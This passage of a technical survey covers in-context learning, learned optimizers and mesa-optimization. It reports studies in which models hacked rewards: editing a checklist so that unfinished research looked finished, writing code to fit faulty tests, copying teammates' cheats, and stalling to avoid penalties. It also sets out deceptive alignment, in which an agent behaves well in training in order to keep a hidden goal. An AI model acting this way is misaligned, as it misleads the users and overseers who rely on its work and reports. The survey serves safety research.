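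### Learning from reward in context

A model can also learn in context from rewards. In RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, a recurrent network receives its last action and the resulting reward along with each new observation. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same task and is reset when the task changes. A hand-designed reinforcement learning rule trains the weights to maximize total reward over all the episodes, so the network can sometimes get a higher total by exploring in the first one. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task through its memory alone.

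On small problems, the trained networks did about as well as hand-designed algorithms with theoretical guarantees. They did noticeably worse on the hardest bandit problems, where an agent must find the best of 50 options by trying them.

Algorithm Distillation, from Laskin and colleagues in 2022, needs no reward signal in its outer loop. The researchers recorded ordinary reinforcement learning agents as they improved on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions from these histories. On new tasks, the transformer improved with experience while its weights stayed fixed, and it could need less experience than the algorithm it had copied. Its input had to span several episodes, since one episode is too short to show improvement. A transformer trained only on expert play didn't learn to improve in this way.

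In RL², people choose the reward, and training can reinforce any strategy that earns it. Algorithm Distillation instead trains a model to imitate a learner that people have chosen, so they can compare the result with a known algorithm. Either kind of model could pick up harmful behaviour from its input.

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared meta-trained recurrent agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction and bandit problems simple enough to have a known best solution. The two kinds of agent behaved almost identically, and their internal computations were also similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other.

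"Optimal" here means optimal for the tasks in meta-training. Suppose a model trained to predict coin flips is given three heads in four flips. If every bias was equally common in training, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is 67%. If half the training coins landed heads 90% of the time and the rest 10%, it is 89%. Both models are Bayes-optimal, but at most one gives the right estimate for the coins it is used on. Evidence that an agent is Bayes-optimal should therefore reassure people only as far as they know how the new tasks compare with those in meta-training.

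### A learner built into the architecture

Researchers can avoid guessing at part of the algorithm by writing it into the network. Von Oswald and colleagues did this in 2025 with MesaNet, a language model architecture. Its central layer fits a linear map $\Phi_t$ from the keys to the values so far, then applies the map to the current query:

$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \sum_{i\le t} c_{t,i}\,\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \text{penalty}(\Phi), \qquad \text{output} = \Phi_t q_t$$

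The factors $c_{t,i}$ let older tokens count for less, and the penalty keeps the map from growing too large, as in ridge regression. This layer solves the whole problem at every token using conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, whereas linear attention takes one gradient step. With equal weights and a penalty of strength 0.1, its prediction for the two-example problem would be $3\times10/5.1 = 5.88$, close to the correct 6.

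At around a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent architectures, especially on tasks that required a long context. It takes more computation to run because it solves an optimization problem at each token.

An auditor can read each layer's objective and solver in the code, and can measure how far the solver is from the exact solution on any input. This measurement isn't possible for an algorithm inferred only from probes. But ordinary training still chooses the keys, values and queries, and MesaNet stacks many such layers with other learned components in between. So it is still as hard as in any other network to determine what each layer's data represent and what the whole model learns from a prompt.

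## How learning after deployment changes a model's behaviour

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but its behaviour also depends on its input. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the model computes

$$p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{context},\ \text{question})$$

Freezing $\theta$ fixes this function, but not the contexts that people, tools and other models will supply. Pre-release tests cover only some of those contexts. Others that arise in use may contain the model's own earlier attempts, their scores or another agent's work. In-context learning can turn any of this material into a change in behaviour that the tests did not measure.

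### Broad misalignment from eight examples

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that a few examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any change to the weights.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which features of a prompt lead a model to give misaligned answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. They presented the same advice either as examples of an assistant's replies or as documents to consult, and a second model judged the answers. The rate of misaligned answers was below 1% with the documents and 30 percentage points higher with the example replies. With advice about extreme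 sports, the difference was 32 points.

The gap barely shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. Asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen the example replies recommended cutting off the user's social support. The model that had seen the documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

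Harmful text in the prompt produced misaligned answers only when the prompt also presented it as behaviour to continue. Safe advice of the same length never produced them, even with an instruction to continue in the same style. Counting harmful passages in a model's input would therefore measure this risk poorly.

The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap with the financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Separately, inputs with very many harmful examples can weaken the effect of safety training in some models.

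### Optimizing a score during use

A model can also learn in context from feedback on its work. If the feedback is flawed, the model's score may improve while its work doesn't. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. It resembles the evaluator exploitation seen in program search, but it happens within a single input.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 played both the author and the judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier drafts gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. The shared history therefore seems to have caused the inflation.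 When the author and judge saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

The harmful errors in a score are those that favour particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which an evaluator adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The same paper cites a prompt search in which one change raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model imitate the expected wording, but it identified defects no more precisely than before.

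Later in 2024, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues told models their reward after each attempt and asked them to reflect before trying again (*Honesty to Subterfuge*). In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2% of runs with reflection. The rate reached 97% for the most susceptible model.

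The two studies give conflicting evidence about whether stronger models are safer. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, while the more capable models in the checklist task found the exploit more often and sooner. One possible reason is that the essay problem came from poor judgement, which is less of a problem in more capable models, whereas the checklist exploit took some skill to find. The checklist task also offered no honest way to get a high reward, so its exploit rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work.

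*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise programs for problems that had honest solutions. It showed them one failed test at a time, but swapped the expected answers of two tests so that both were wrong. All six models' programs got worse over repeated revisions. Often a model concluded that it had misread the problem and rewrote a correct program to solve a different one. This is closer to misplaced trust than to cheating, but the user still ends up with a broken program.

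### How cheating spread between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents to report an impossible task and forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs. When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke that rule.

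Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. In that experiment the cheats arose on their own, so the agents who saw one may also have had problems that made cheating easier. Other experiments removed this doubt by planting the cheat:

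| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

If one record in ten contained such a cheat, GPT-4.1's overall rate would be about 17%, nearly twice the rate in a test without cheats.

Luna's cheating rate of 44% was far above the 7% for agents working alone, although neither group had seen an example of cheating. Most of the difference came from a sentence telling teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it.

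Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals permission and demonstrates a method that works, while a rejected cheat still demonstrates the method.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one persistent cheater. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, no agent copied the cheater, so the spread depended heavily on the task. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and they don't show how often a first cheat would appear in real work.

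### Saved notes and changing weights

Context normally disappears when a conversation ends, but many agents save notes for later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software bugs three times and summarize the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. The summaries came from ordinary bug fixing, so a filter for harmful text might well have let them through.

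Other systems change the model's weights. Test-time training updates a model on the questions it is answering, without using the correct answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that samples 64 answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common one. If 40 of the 64 answers are "12", those 40 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, whether or not 12 is correct.

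When applied to maths problems alone, this method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 24.0% to 37.7%. It barely changed how often five small models complied with harmful requests, except that one model became much safer on one of the three test sets. When the researchers added 50 harmless requests of other kinds to the maths problems, compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models they examined. The researchers attribute this to rewarding agreement, which they say strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, in this case following instructions. A developer who tested the method only on maths would have missed the problem.

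In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make lasting updates to itself by writing its own fine-tuning data and choosing its own training settings. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data. When they measured two such models every ten steps, the scores fell gradually, so no single update would have looked alarming.

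The clearest case of a deployed model that keeps learning is Composer, a coding model in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, runs tests and releases a new version as often as every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

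Composer's training rewarded two unwanted habits. The training code discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark. That is plausible when a model stops editing code, but less plausible when it introduces a security flaw that users don't notice.

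A system can slowly get worse even if every new version is tested. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise the score on a time-limited test while reducing the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time. Suppose a system can solve 20 tasks, but all too slowly to count towards the score. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task and unable to solve another. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10, but the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The paper recommends occasionally testing with a larger time limit.

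These forms of learning differ in how long they last and how easily people can undo them:

| What changes | How long it lasts | Status in late 2026 | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the input | Until someone clears it | Ordinary use | Start a new conversation |
| Saved notes | Across tasks | In use in agents | Delete the notes |
| Fast memory, such as the maps MesaNet fits as it reads | One input | Mostly research | Reset the memory |
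| Weights, from users' reactions | Until a later update changes them | Deployed at Cursor | Restore an earlier version |
| Weights, from the model's own answers or data | Until a later update changes them | Mostly research | Restore an earlier version |

### Resets, corrections and better training

Operators can log a context, limit what enters it and clear it, though logs help only if someone reads them and recognizes the problem. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so a new context removed most of the difference. But a reset also removes anything useful the agent had learned.

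Models can also learn corrections in context. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Liu and colleagues found that a system message, which contains the operator's instructions, could stop the harmful examples from having an effect. The rate of misaligned answers was between 40% and 56% without a system message, and zero in all four conditions with one that marked the examples as untrusted evidence. They did not test prompts optimized to get around the message.

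A model can sometimes repair flawed instructions itself. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited a loophole in their instructions 50% to 70% of the time. When the researchers had them criticize their own answers and then rewrite the instructions, exploitation usually fell by more than 90%.

Training can also increase or reduce reward hacking. In Chen and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on correct tests raised the number of reward hacks by one 8-billion-parameter model from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training lowered the number to 85, but slightly worsened results on a separate coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

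Reward hacking can become less common as agents repeatedly improve themselves. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of agents' attempts to speed up code for graphics chips improved a test score without improving the real task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar test on agents that repeatedly rewrote the software around their language model. Later versions exploited the score less often than earlier ones, although nobody had selected them for that. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

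A learned optimizer is in one respect easier to test than in-context learning, because developers can remove it once training ends and test a model that it will no longer update. In-context learning continues for as long as people use the model. A product like Composer loses this advantage because its learning rule keeps running for as long as the company trains on its users' reactions.

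## Whether a model that learns has goals of its own

A model that improves at a task during use might only be fitting the data in its input, or it might be choosing outputs to bring about some result, possibly not the one its developers trained it to produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) sets out the standard argument that this can happen and coins the term mesa-optimizer.

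### The argument from 2019

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

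Training a neural network is a search for parameters that do well on a loss or reward, which is called the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Making the base objective match what people want is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

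The argument has three premises:

1. Training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer.
2. Training selects the model's objective only through the model's behaviour on the training tasks.
3. Some new situations will separate objectives that led to the same behaviour in training.

If all three hold, a model can do well throughout training and then competently pursue something else.

The main reason to expect search is that training tasks are diverse. Suppose training has to prepare a model for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different strategy. Hubinger and colleagues count the work in bits, one for each time a search halves the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them all on ready-made responses, or spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that does $x$ bits of search whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

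$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

If training must use 100 bits to build in each bit of search, so that $f(x)=100x$, search is better than ready-made responses when $N$ is above 100 and worse when it is below. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They add that a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it produces, since a method for solving any maze may take less space to store than the list of turns for one long maze. Pressure towards simple models would therefore favour search, while limits on computing time would discourage it.

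"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates an ambiguous objective with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for anything red earns the same reward, and its behaviour differs only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. More informative training doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward is for lighting the lamp, but an agent whose objective is to press the button acts exactly like one whose objective is to light the lamp, so training based only on behaviour can't favour one objective over the other.

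The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, where a model does well in training to keep its own objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can modify it only after the first two episodes. If it goes to B immediately, training makes it seek A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can reach B in the other three episodes. To act this way, a model needs an objective that extends beyond its next parameter update, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

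### Fitting data and seeking outcomes

In-context gradient descent is optimization in a sense, but its objective is only to fit examples already in the input. The answer it produces doesn't depend on what people will do with that answer. A model that seeks outcomes would compare possible answers by their consequences.

In-context gradient descent therefore supports the first premise only weakly. When it fails on unfamiliar data, it makes a bad prediction rather than pursuing a different goal.

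Models that learn from rewards in context are a closer match, and Hubinger and colleagues named RL² as one of the existing systems closest to mesa-optimization. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a recent example, ORBIT. It trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack to maximize total reward over several episodes, then tests it on different games, such as Mastermind. A high score on the new games wouldn't show that the model compares plans, because good exploration habits could be enough.

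The distinction between fitting and seeking also becomes less clear when a model's predictions affect the data it will later have to predict.

### An incentive that an outer loop revealed

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents two small tests for this. In both, a learner can do better in the long run by changing its own future inputs, although its learning rule is supposed to optimize only present performance.

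In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error on that step. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces it to about 1.25. SGD doesn't learn this second strategy, because its gradient reflects only the current step's error, which pulls the prediction back to zero.

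The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Reward | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The discount factor is zero, so the inner loop rewards only the current round and the agent should learn to defect.

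With ordinary learning rules, the learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, without changing the loss or rewards. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their learning rates. With large populations, learners often manipulated the second prediction or cooperated with their future selves. More frequent selection also made this behavior more common.

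One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. When the researchers replaced population-based training in the outer loop with reinforcement learning on the total reward of each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that keeps cooperating scores 0 and one that keeps defecting scores −0.5, so copying the top scorers can favour cooperators even though each would gain by defecting. The same correlation skewed the estimates in Q-learning, a hand-designed rule that estimates the value of each action. Without any outer loop, Q-learning ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting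 conditions the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now, the later benefit goes to whichever learner takes over that copy next, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

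Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation. A recommender predicted which news articles users would click, and its recommendations changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, it caused larger changes at the same accuracy. Swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The researchers think this is because the copies of the user population drift apart, so the best recommendations differ between them.

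The learners in the two small tests had only one or two adjustable numbers, too few to run an internal search or represent an objective. The outer loop selected for long-term results, and the learners' behaviour reflected that. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for mesa-optimization, but it is good evidence of a simpler risk, that an agent can act for the long term even if its own learning rule uses only the immediate reward. This risk may be smaller for learned optimizers, because meta-training an optimizer changes only the rule, while population-based training copies whole learners.

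### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that adapts within an episode. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and receives its past reward as an input. In training, an expert bot often showed the right order and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

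The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot past the obstacles, collected one penalty after another, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck is an ordinary failure of ability, and here it would have led to fewer penalties than following the bot.

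This result is relevant to an objection to the second premise. If a model receives its reward as an input, the simplest objective might be to make that number large. Such an objective would carry over to new tasks, because the model would not need to store what each task rewards. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model whose objective points to outside information in this way might be simpler than one that stores the full base objective.

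Shah and colleagues' agent had its reward available but didn't use it to correct its course, probably because it never had to in training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that the agent trained only with near-perfect experts, and suggests that more varied partners would teach it when to stop imitating. A model trained on tasks where the reward is the only reliable guide might well learn to rely on it. That would improve inner alignment but leave outer alignment unsolved, since people can specify a reward badly and a model may find ways to tamper with it.

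More varied training did work in a simpler game from the same study, where agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps.

Variety helps less if the situations that reveal a wrong goal are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can then leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 99.9% of the possible reward, so training does little to change this behavior. The paper proposes minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the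 agent's reward and the best possible reward in the same maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner would do badly by this measure, because it misses the whole reward in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves that training which comes close to the minimum is robust to goal misgeneralization. But people still have to include a maze like that in the training set.

### Heuristics or internal search

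None of these experiments shows that the agent had a goal inside it. Shah and colleagues deliberately define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, without requiring an internal goal or search. Following the bot could be a habit rather than a goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) gives evidence for this kind of explanation in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents earn a reward for reaching a coin but can learn a different goal. The agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin, which it would have needed to do to have the right goal.

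Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of their time to be collections of such heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. That reason has weakened since 2019, because reasoning models now do long calculations before each answer.

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded internal plans from an agent trained only by reward, and found signs that it sometimes considers variations on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type.

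The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers could make the agent take a different action in 88% of cases by changing the numbers in the channels for box and player movement.

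The plans also don't quite reflect the base objective. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter path, but only because that path connects to its target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and contrast their Sokoban network with transformers that do regression in context. Whether the network fits the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads that definition. The network clearly builds and discards plans, but the nearest thing it has to an explicit objective is the strength of the paths. Hubinger and colleagues said that no general and precise definition of an optimizer existed, and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.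 Still, the network makes it hard to argue that training produces only heuristics. It plans moves in a single game and doesn't learn new tasks, so it provides little evidence about the goals of a model that does.

### Whether failures follow a stable objective

The argument also assumes that a model with the wrong objective would pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

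$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 7, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared error is also 9, but all from variance. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

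Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimizer's steps towards the minimum of a quadratic loss. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers argue that systems which optimize a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so people shouldn't expect a model to become one without considerable effort.

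This is evidence against the idea that a model pursues one wrong goal in everything it does, but it leaves room for narrower versions. The vanishingly small fraction of systems that are exact optimizers offers limited reassurance, because training doesn't pick systems at random and a rough optimizer could be dangerous too. The transformers copied individual steps and got no reward for reaching the minimum, so reinforcement learning might produce steadier behaviour. The language models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. Most importantly, the tests measured errors against known correct answers, so they would have missed a hidden goal that didn't affect the models' answers. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention, since a flaw in the training objective would remain even if a model pursued that objective perfectly.

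### Whether Celo2 could have a goal

Hubinger and colleagues exclude learned optimizers from their argument. They use "meta-optimizer" for a system whose assigned task is to optimize, and reserve "mesa-optimizer" for a model that optimizes because this helps with some other task. But a learned optimizer is also a trained network, so one can ask whether it could meet the argument's premises.

Celo2 almost certainly could not have goals of its own. Its network of roughly 200 weights works in a single pass, with no loop for comparing alternatives. The code that Moudgil and colleagues published gives the network neither the loss nor the step number, so it has no direct measure of how well training is going or how much is left. Its only memory is a set of running averages whose formulas people wrote, so it can't store a plan. Meta-training used fixed sets of images, so it could not have rewarded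 Celo2 for influencing future data. Celo2 can still fail on unfamiliar models, but as with a badly chosen step size, the failure would not come from pursuing a goal.

The answer is less certain for larger rules. VeLO's recurrent network takes in the loss and the fraction of the run completed. It tends to let the loss rise before a late drop, which resembles the sacrifices that Krueger and colleagues saw and probably has the same explanation, since VeLO's outer loop scored only the final loss. DiscoRL's network has a memory that lasts for an agent's lifetime, and its updates change what data the agent sees next. Both rules have more capacity for an internal search than Celo2, but there seems to be no evidence that either runs one.

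A large model trained with Celo2 could meet all three premises even though Celo2 can't. If several objectives fit the training data equally well, the choice of optimizer might affect which one the model learns, just as it affects which of several exact solutions a network reaches. Researchers do not seem to have tested this.

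## Reading a discovered rule

People can rule out goals in Celo2 by reading its code. An auditor would want to know three things about any discovered rule: what it computes, when its behaviour changes, and why the outer loop or search selected it. In principle, the auditor can work out the first two from the code or weights, but the third also requires a record of the search.

### Finding momentum in a recurrent network

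*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to explain how learned optimizers work. It studied small recurrent networks whose only input was a parameter's gradient. The researchers meta-trained one optimizer on each of four tasks: linear regression, a two-variable test function with a curved valley, a small network that separates two crescents of points, and a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. Each optimizer beat Adam, momentum and a third hand-designed rule on average training loss, although the researchers had tuned those rules by trying 2,500 settings per task.

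Their analysis treats the optimizer's memory as a point that moves at every step. If the gradient stays at zero, the memory settles at a fixed point, where another step leaves it unchanged. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear formula. An invented optimizer with a single number of memory, $h$, shows why this helps:

$$h \leftarrow \tanh(0.9h + g), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.01h$$

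The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 but barely changes small ones. With a gradient $g$ of zero, the memory settles at the fixed point $h = 0$. Near that point the rule is approximately $h \leftarrow 0.9h + g$. This is momentum, in which each gradient is added to the memory and its contribution then shrinks by 10% per step. The 0.9 is the derivative of the new memory with respect to the old one at the fixed point.

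A real learned optimizer has many memory units, so this derivative is a matrix. Its eigenvalues $\beta_j$ do the job of the 0.9, each for one combination $v_j$ of the memory units:

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

In one optimizer for linear regression, a single combination dominated. Its $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ matched the best settings for hand-designed momentum, and when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran that combination alone, it reproduced the whole network's behaviour almost exactly. This is strong evidence for their explanation because they tested it by running it in place of the network. With further meta-training, the optimizer began to beat momentum, and the match was no longer complete.

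### When the behaviour changes

The invented optimizer also clips large gradients. Starting from $h = 0$, a gradient of 3 gives $h = 0.995$ and a gradient of 30 gives almost exactly 1, so the parameter hardly moves any further. The optimizer also lowers its own learning rate after a period of large gradients, as Adam does by a different method. A long run of gradients of 0.5 holds $h$ at about 0.85. If the gradient then returns to around zero, a small change in it has only 58% of the effect it would have had at $h = 0$.

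Maheswaranathan and colleagues found both mechanisms in their learned optimizers. The optimizers for linear regression and digit classification had also learned a learning-rate schedule. Even without any gradient, their memory drifted from its starting state towards a fixed point, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell as it drifted.

The digit optimizer was the hardest to explain. It spread momentum over several eigenvalues and had a line of fixed points. It used lower learning rates for biases than for weights, although nothing in its input identified them. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the size of their gradients, but stress that they found only a correlation. Above a certain size, larger gradients also led to smaller steps. This happened with several random starts, and the researchers don't know what benefit it has, if any. An auditor could see from the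 curve when the optimizer does this, but not why meta-training led to it.

### Larger optimizers

Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of an optimizer as large as VeLO. Metz and colleagues studied VeLO's behavior by measuring its step sizes and changing the planned length of training, and they listed reverse engineering as an open question. The fixed-point method would be harder to apply to VeLO because one of the network's inputs, the fraction of the run completed, changes at every step, so a fixed point found early in training may not exist later. The network's output is also harder to interpret because it sets the weights of a second network.

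Celo2 should be much easier to read, because people can test its small network by changing one input at a time. The published evidence is still mostly behavioural. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2's norms, which measure overall size, changed during ImageNet training much as AdamW's did, while VeLO's changed in a less familiar way. Celo2's normalization probably explains much of the similarity. The network controls the direction of the update, which norms reveal little about. The probes of DiscoRL's predictions likewise showed what information was present but not how the rule turned it into updates.

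### Fitting a formula to a network

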